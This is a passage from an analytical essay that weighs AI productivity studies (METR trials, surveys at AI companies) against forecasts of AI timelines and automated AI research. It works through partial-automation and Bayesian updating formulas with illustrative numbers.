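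All four of these doubts concern ability, so a large gain for experts on difficult work would damage them badly.

### When AI does part of the job

Suppose AI does a fraction f of a job and the person spends no time on that part. A job that used to take T hours now takes (1 − f) × T, so

speed-up = T / ((1 − f) × T) = 1 / (1 − f).

This is Amdahl's law for the case where AI's share of the work takes no time, and it gives the same result as the formula for output per hour with a time change of −f. If a person still spends a fraction c of an hour on instructions and checking for each hour of work that AI takes over, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − f + c × f). The last column of the table uses c = 0.25.

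| Share of the job done by AI | Hours left of a 40-hour job | Speed-up at no time cost | Speed-up with 15 minutes of supervision per hour taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 4 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 100 | 3.9 |

People with short timelines can point to how steeply the third column rises. If AI takes over another ten percentage points of a job every year, the speed-up is 1.25 after two years, close to what several trials have found. It reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine. Anyone who expected the slow gains of the first two years to continue would be badly wrong, even though AI took over the work at a constant pace.

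In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa bases a forecast on the same formula. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, his model's median date for AI doing over 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. He chose the formula to be cautious. In the model, AI never takes over all of the work, and doing more of the fast parts can't make up for the slow ones. In most simulations, research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. One commenter thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040.

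Sceptics can use the formula too, because it gives the speed-up for any f but doesn't show how f will grow. AI probably takes over the easiest parts of a job first, so each further 10% may take longer than the last. If f stays at 60%, the speed-up never passes 2.5, however fast AI does its share. If c is a quarter, supervision limits the speed-up to 4 even with complete automation, until people stop checking.

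Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports a rule of thumb from METR about tasks at a model's 50% time horizon. The model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Someone whose whole job consisted of such tasks would work 1.5 times as fast by delegating the first third to the model. Letting the model retry the second third until it succeeded would raise the speed-up to 3 times, if recognising a success took no time, but any further gain would require a better model.

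Critics of the sceptical argument often say that a trial of people using AI doesn't measure what happens once AI works without them, when no one has to supervise it and a company can run as many copies as it can afford. But METR's first trial did allow for full automation. The developers could hand over a whole task, and if AI had been able to finish it to their standard, their working time would have fallen almost to zero. Their working time rose instead, which is good evidence that AI couldn't do such tasks alone in early 2025, though it doesn't indicate how many years away that ability was.

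The second premise still stands, because nobody has disputed the measurements. The first premise is weaker than it looked, because gains can stay modest for most of the way to full automation. Evidence that the remaining work is much harder for AI than the work it already does would strengthen the first premise again.

### Whether the studies are out of date

METR's first trial ended in June 2025, and tools have changed a lot since. A developer who took part writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he used to lose part of his time savings to fixing the same few violations of coding conventions. Stored instructions could have prevented many of these violations, and Cursor has since made such instructions easier to write.

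Wiblin dates the important change to the end of 2025. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop, and two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin thinks models had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task, until handing over a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself. If he is right, trials from before the change are a poor guide to gains after it, because many tasks may have become faster to hand over within a few months.

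Sceptics have good reason to be wary of this reply. METR's developers were also sure that AI was speeding them up. And because a trial takes months to run and models improve every few months, anyone can dismiss any trial as out of date, in which case no trial could ever count against large gains. Studies of newer tools have still shown modest results: about a quarter more merged pull requests at Microsoft in early 2026, and changes in task time of −18% and −4% in METR's second trial, though METR warns that this trial probably understates the speed-up.

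Wiblin also argues that businesses must be getting real value from AI because they spend so much on it. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026. The rent for the H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% after coding agents took off in December, although computing power normally gets cheaper. His conclusion seems right, but a small productivity gain is enough to justify the spending. The company that set out to double its pull requests was paying $856 per developer a month for Claude Code in April 2026. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, the tool pays for itself once she becomes about 5% more productive.

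The age of the tools does not affect the first premise. The second premise holds for tools up to early 2026, but hardly any controlled measurements exist to support or contradict it for the agents of late 2026.

### The level and the trend

Forecasters with short timelines usually care less about how much AI helps today than about how quickly that is changing. If the trend in time horizons is steady, any complaint that METR's figures are too generous translates into a delay:

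delay = doubling time × log₂(factor by which the horizon is overstated).

Wiblin thinks that someone who knew the code well might in some cases need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's human testers take. A tenfold overstatement of METR's time horizons would equal 3.3 doublings. Even an error that large would delay a forecast by about 13 months if horizons double every four months, or 23 months if they double every seven.

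The trend might not continue, however, and it might not apply to ordinary work. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* stressed how few points the chart had, and noted that METR's extrapolation put a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. It doubted that even a one-month horizon would be enough, because important new ideas may take as long as a doctoral thesis. Progress on tidy tasks has since been faster than METR's extrapolation. If the best models are already at about 40 hours and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

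It is much less clear whether gains at work follow the same curve as time horizons. The nearest thing to a time series is the survey by METR (2026), in which technical workers put the value gain from AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The estimated gain grew by about 54% in a year, while time horizons grew roughly eightfold.

Even with these three numbers, the extrapolation depends on the method chosen. If the gain grew by another 54%, it would reach 3.1x in March 2027. But in the partial-automation formula, speed-ups of 1.3x and 2x correspond to AI doing 23% and 50% of the work. If that share rose by another 27 percentage points, to 77%, the gain would reach 4.3x. The respondents' own forecast of 2.5x implies a share of only 60%, so they expect automation to slow down. The starting figures may also be exaggerated.

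This exchange weakens the word "already" in the first premise. A 1.2-fold speed-up could precede transformation by three years or by thirty, depending on how fast it is rising. But the sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that productivity is rising, not just benchmark scores. The best controlled evidence is that AI's effect on task time among METR's returning developers changed from +19% to −18%, but that result comes from ten people. The second premise still stands because it concerns the level of gains.

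### Speeding up AI research alone

AI could also speed up work at a few laboratories while the rest of the economy hardly changes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, is unusually explicit about how productivity relates to timelines. His rough guess in April 2026 was that, without AI, Anthropic's technical staff would have to work 1.55 times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be just as well off.

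If the answer were really 4 times, Greenblatt would move his median for an automated coder from 4 years away to about 1.3, and his median for *AI R&D parity* from 5 years away to 2.5. AI R&D parity is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Nearly all of the change would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards. He therefore accepts a version of the sceptics' first premise, with AI researchers as the skilled users.

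He also estimates how much a gain for staff speeds up AI progress as a whole:

pace of research = (speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In his model, about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. If staff work 1.55 times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 1.27 times as fast and AI progress about 1.18 times as fast. If staff work 4 times as fast, AI progress goes about 1.75 times as fast. He is unsure of the model's exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the staff exponent.

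METR's later assessment implies that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that would require staff to work about 4.2 times as fast, slightly above the level that he said would radically shorten his timeline. METR's estimate is too rough to show whether staff had reached that level, because its low and high ends correspond to staff speed-ups of under 2 and about 9 times. It also covers only progress on well-specified tasks.

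The forum writer raises two good objections to the idea that AI research will speed up first. One is that the argument is circular, because faster trial and error leads to human-level AI only if trial and error with current methods can get there, which is the point in dispute. The writer also asks why any help from AI isn't already part of the measured trend. Commenters replied that AI research includes many tasks that take less than a month, so AI can speed it up long before it can do everything. They added that five years of trial and error had taken AI from machines that couldn't talk to ones that write programs. The charge of circularity is fair against someone who simply assumes that current methods will suffice, but much less so against someone who extrapolates from that record.

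Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system, where better technical design can't remove them. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Greenblatt's experiments give some support to both sides. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he describes giving agents large software projects whose results were easy and inexpensive to check. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code quality was low. On an AI research problem that people had already heavily optimised, the agents made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They had few good ideas, chose poorly among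 them and spent most of their time on small adjustments. He thinks little current AI research is as easy to check as the software projects, so a laboratory whose agents excelled at easily checked work would soon run into other limits.

The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form: large gains should appear among AI researchers before AI replaces them. Small gains at banks, schools or open-source projects are weak evidence about gains among AI researchers. Small gains inside the laboratories would be stronger evidence for the sceptic, but the second premise is weakest there. Slow adoption could still delay the effect on the economy.

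### How forecasters have reacted

Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone with a short timeline who revised it because of a productivity study. After METR published its slowdown result, he wrote that it had lengthened his timeline somewhat.

Greenblatt also lengthened his timeline in 2025, but for a different reason. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development from about 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. He had thought it plausible that models would jump to an eight-hour time horizon by the time he wrote, and they hadn't. Progress in 2025 was still somewhat faster than its historical rate, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days.

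He also calculated that a short timeline, with a model succeeding at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, would require horizons to double every 96 days on average. He gave that a chance of about 25%, and he expected that getting from there to automating all research engineering would take well over a year. This reasoning does not depend on how much AI was helping people at work.

Both men have since shortened their timelines again. By April 2026 Greenblatt had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%, because several new models had exceeded his expectations and agents had done so well on the large software projects. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Greenblatt was still far from the most aggressive forecasters.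 In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at around 6%.

These forecasters can be criticised for lengthening their timelines a little when a trial disappoints and shortening them a lot when a new model impresses them. The criticism is partly fair, since first-hand impressions misled the developers in METR's trial. But Greenblatt could inspect the software his agents had produced and compare it with existing products, which is better evidence than feeling faster. He also says his mind would be changed by a measurement of the productivity gain inside AI companies. He calls the size of that gain an unusually tractable point of disagreement, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if it proved much smaller than they believe. He wants third parties to interview staff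 and managers who understand exactly which kind of gain they are estimating.

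## Updating a timeline forecast on a productivity result, with numbers

METR's slowdown result lengthened Kokotajlo's timeline somewhat. A forecaster can put a number on "somewhat" with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a forecast of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Then

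new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the forecast is right / chance of the result if it is wrong).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *likelihood ratio*.

### A worked example

All the probabilities here are illustrative.

1. State the rival forecasts. A forecaster gives 20% to transformative AI by 2030 and 80% to a later date or never.
2. Ask how likely the result was under each. She thinks a trial like METR's in early 2025 had a 40% chance of finding a slowdown if the short timeline is right, and 60% if it is wrong.
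3. Multiply the odds by the ratio: 0.25 × 40/60 ≈ 0.167. Convert back to a probability: 0.167 / 1.167 ≈ 14%.
4. Do the same with the next result. If a later trial's findings are 1.2 times likelier under the short timeline, the odds rise to 0.2 and the forecast to about 17%.

METR's second trial could be that later result, though it is weak enough evidence that the ratio should be close to 1.

A result can be very surprising and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Nobody predicted the slowdown, and if people with short and long timelines thought it equally unlikely, the result gives no reason to prefer either view.

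She can check the second step by considering the opposite result. If the slowdown lowers her forecast to 14%, a trial without a slowdown must raise it. Such a trial had a 60% chance under the short timeline and 40% otherwise, so it would have raised her forecast to 27%. A sceptic who would have dismissed a speed-up can't treat the slowdown as strong evidence, nor can an optimist count only a speed-up.

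| Likelihood ratio | Forecast of 10% becomes | Forecast of 20% becomes | Forecast of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12% | 23% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 18% | 47% |
| 0.67 | 7% | 14% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 5% | 17% |

A study with a likelihood ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 moves a 20% forecast by less than two percentage points, so it should barely matter. Most forecasters' starting numbers are uncertain by more than that. Greenblatt, whose numbers are more careful than most, calls his own guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" in a post for Redwood Research.

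He cut his published probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, which implies a ratio of about 0.53 for everything he had learned about AI progress in 2025 up to the release of GPT-5. Even so, a reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether he was overreacting to one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. By comparison, a ratio of 0.67 is already a large update for a single trial with 16 developers.

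### Choosing the two probabilities

The 80% in the example groups together people who may agree only on the date. Epoch AI points out that someone with a long timeline needn't expect slow benchmark progress, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. The forecaster should therefore split the 80% before estimating how likely the result was.

| View | Before | Chance of a slowdown | After |
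|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2030 | 20% | 40% | 14% |
| Later, because adoption is slow | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| Later, because AI lacks some ability | 40% | 70% | 50% |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all three products (0.56). The short timeline again ends up at 14%, but the slow-adoption view also becomes less likely.

The probabilities should also describe the study METR ran. Suppose a trial across many skilled jobs found that AI slowed people down. The forecaster might give that result a 15% chance under the short timeline and 60% otherwise, which would cut her 20% to 6%. But METR tested experts on huge projects they knew well, where a slowdown is less surprising even if AI is improving fast, so she raises the 15% to 30%. The tools were also from early 2025, almost five years before her deadline, so she raises it again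 to 40%. These changes already account for the study's setting and date, so she shouldn't shrink the ratio again at the end.

The update should be smaller when the result overlaps with evidence she has already counted. Suppose she had already lowered her forecast because METR's staff found nothing they could merge in a sample of code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A slowdown with the same model would then surprise her less, whether or not transformation is imminent. She might put the probability of a slowdown at 55% if transformation is imminent and 65% if it isn't, and her forecast would fall only from 20% to about 17%.

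### Common errors

Among the developers who returned for METR's second trial, the estimated change in task time with AI was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. The interval includes zero, but on a log scale the estimate lies halfway between no effect and a 33% saving. The trial was therefore about equally likely to produce this result whether AI did nothing or raised output per hour by half. Treating the wide interval as a finding of no effect, as people often do, ignores this uncertainty, and so does quoting the 18% as an established gain, as the posts that Bowley criticises did.

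It's also easy to count the same evidence several times. TFD's estimate that AI saved 6% of task time uses the same data as METR's second trial, so it can refine that result but not confirm it. Separate studies also overlap if they test the same models on similar work. Three independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 0.67 each would cut a 20% forecast to 7%. If the second and third only repeated the first, the forecast should still be 14%.

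An old trial is evidence about the tools it tested, and a forecaster who updated on it in 2025 shouldn't update again each time someone cites it. A new trial with the same result would justify another update. If it found that agents from late 2026 slowed experts down by 19%, she might give that result a 10% chance under the short timeline and a 50% chance otherwise, which would lower her probability of the short timeline from 20% to about 5%.

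Another error is to use evidence about diffusion against a claim about capability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most skilled work by 2030. Flat national productivity in 2026 might be 90% likely if that is true and 95% likely if it isn't, so the forecast would fall only to 19%. Flat productivity is stronger evidence against a forecast that AI will have transformed the economy by 2030.

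Optimists also err when they treat time savings on selected tasks as a gain in overall productivity. In an analysis for METR, Amy Deng estimated that seven staff did the tasks they gave to Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast, which is only a soft upper bound on their overall gain.

### A published forecast based on productivity gains

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began basing its forecasts on *coding uplift*, its term for how many times as fast AI makes software engineers at AI companies. It forecasts when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder falls well short of transformative AI as defined here.

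The project's earlier method extrapolated time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace the engineers. Its forecast also depends heavily on whether horizon growth speeds up. Kwa writes in a note for METR that the one parameter governing this can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

The simplest version of the new method assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

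months left = doubling time × log₂((gain needed − 1) / (gain now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current gain of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required gain of 20x. That gives 5 × log₂(19 / 1), or about 21 months, which is around May 2028. The table holds the required gain at 20x and varies the other two inputs.

| Gain in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
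|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 89 months |
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

The 1.04x and 1.2x come from METR's second trial. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because of the developers missing from the trial. Starting there delays the date by almost two years. But the model still goes from a 4% gain to an Automated Coder within four years, because it assumes that the doublings continue. It can't start from the 0.84x in METR's first trial, because that is a gain of -16%, and doubling a negative gain never makes it positive.

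The doubling time is the weakest input. Kokotajlo's main evidence is that Anthropic staff reported a gain of 1.25x in one survey and 4x in another seven months later. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. He lengthens this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, then to 5 partly out of respect for colleagues who think it is longer. He argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't change the estimate much unless it had grown between the surveys. But the first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code and the second a broader group, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

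METR's survey of technical workers implies slower growth. Its median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027, so the gain above 1x doubles about every 7 months in the first year and every 20 months in the second. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the first rate would put the Automated Coder in early 2029 and the second in late 2033. Neither date corrects his forecast, because the workers were estimating the value of their work and most of them don't work at AI companies. The gap between the dates shows how much the forecast depends on a trend that nobody has measured well.

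A reader of the August post objected that even a huge speed-up might leave engineers indispensable. If AI multiplies the engineers' work, then output without engineers is zero. The reader wanted direct evidence that AI could work without them. This seems right, so the 20x threshold needs support from tests of AI working alone.

Forecasts from uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies, because all three methods feed into the same larger model. The forecasters also admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60% to allow for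 unknown problems.

Changing a forecasting model can shift its timeline more than any new study does. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), model improvements moved the median forecast for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence had.

The group also checks its forecasts against AI 2027, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. By August, the group put overall progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace.

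The August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Anyone estimating the chance of an Automated Coder by a certain date has to allow for delays separately. The AI Futures Project had not published a newer timelines update by late November, so its forecasts don't yet reflect METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled.

### Measurements that would separate the forecasts

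| Measurement | Transformative AI by 2030 | AI lacks some ability | Capable AI, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time that experts save with each new generation of models | Keeps growing, then jumps as checking becomes unnecessary | Levels off on difficult work | Keeps growing for those who use AI heavily |
| Share of AI's unaided work that experts accept | Approaches the share for human work, even on hard tasks | Stays well below it on hard tasks | Approaches the share for human work |
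| Software releases and use, compared with code written | Start to catch up with code | Lag far behind | Lag behind for years |
| Pace of AI research | Doubles, stays doubled and rises further | Rises mainly on easily checked problems, then stalls | Could double while most firms change little |

The best tests of whether AI lacks an ability are how much time it saves experts and how often reviewers accept work it does on its own. Researchers could measure acceptance by repeating METR's blind review with current models and letting the agents revise their work after feedback.

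Data on software releases and use don't distinguish well between the two long timelines, because both predict a lag. The data are still a good test of the short timeline if researchers include business software and don't rely on consumer apps, where demand may limit both releases and use.

Researchers should measure research pace over at least a year and estimate how much of any acceleration comes from AI rather than extra computing power or staff. METR would also like to repeat its survey inside the major AI companies, which would at least make their staff's answers comparable.

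Forecasters learn most from such measurements if they write down their expectations beforehand. Suppose the forecaster who puts 20% on 2030 considers whether, by the end of 2027, maintainers will accept AI-written changes on hard tasks at least 90% as often as human-written ones. She gives this a 70% chance under the short timeline and 25% otherwise. Her forecast rises to 41% if it happens and falls to 9% if it doesn't.
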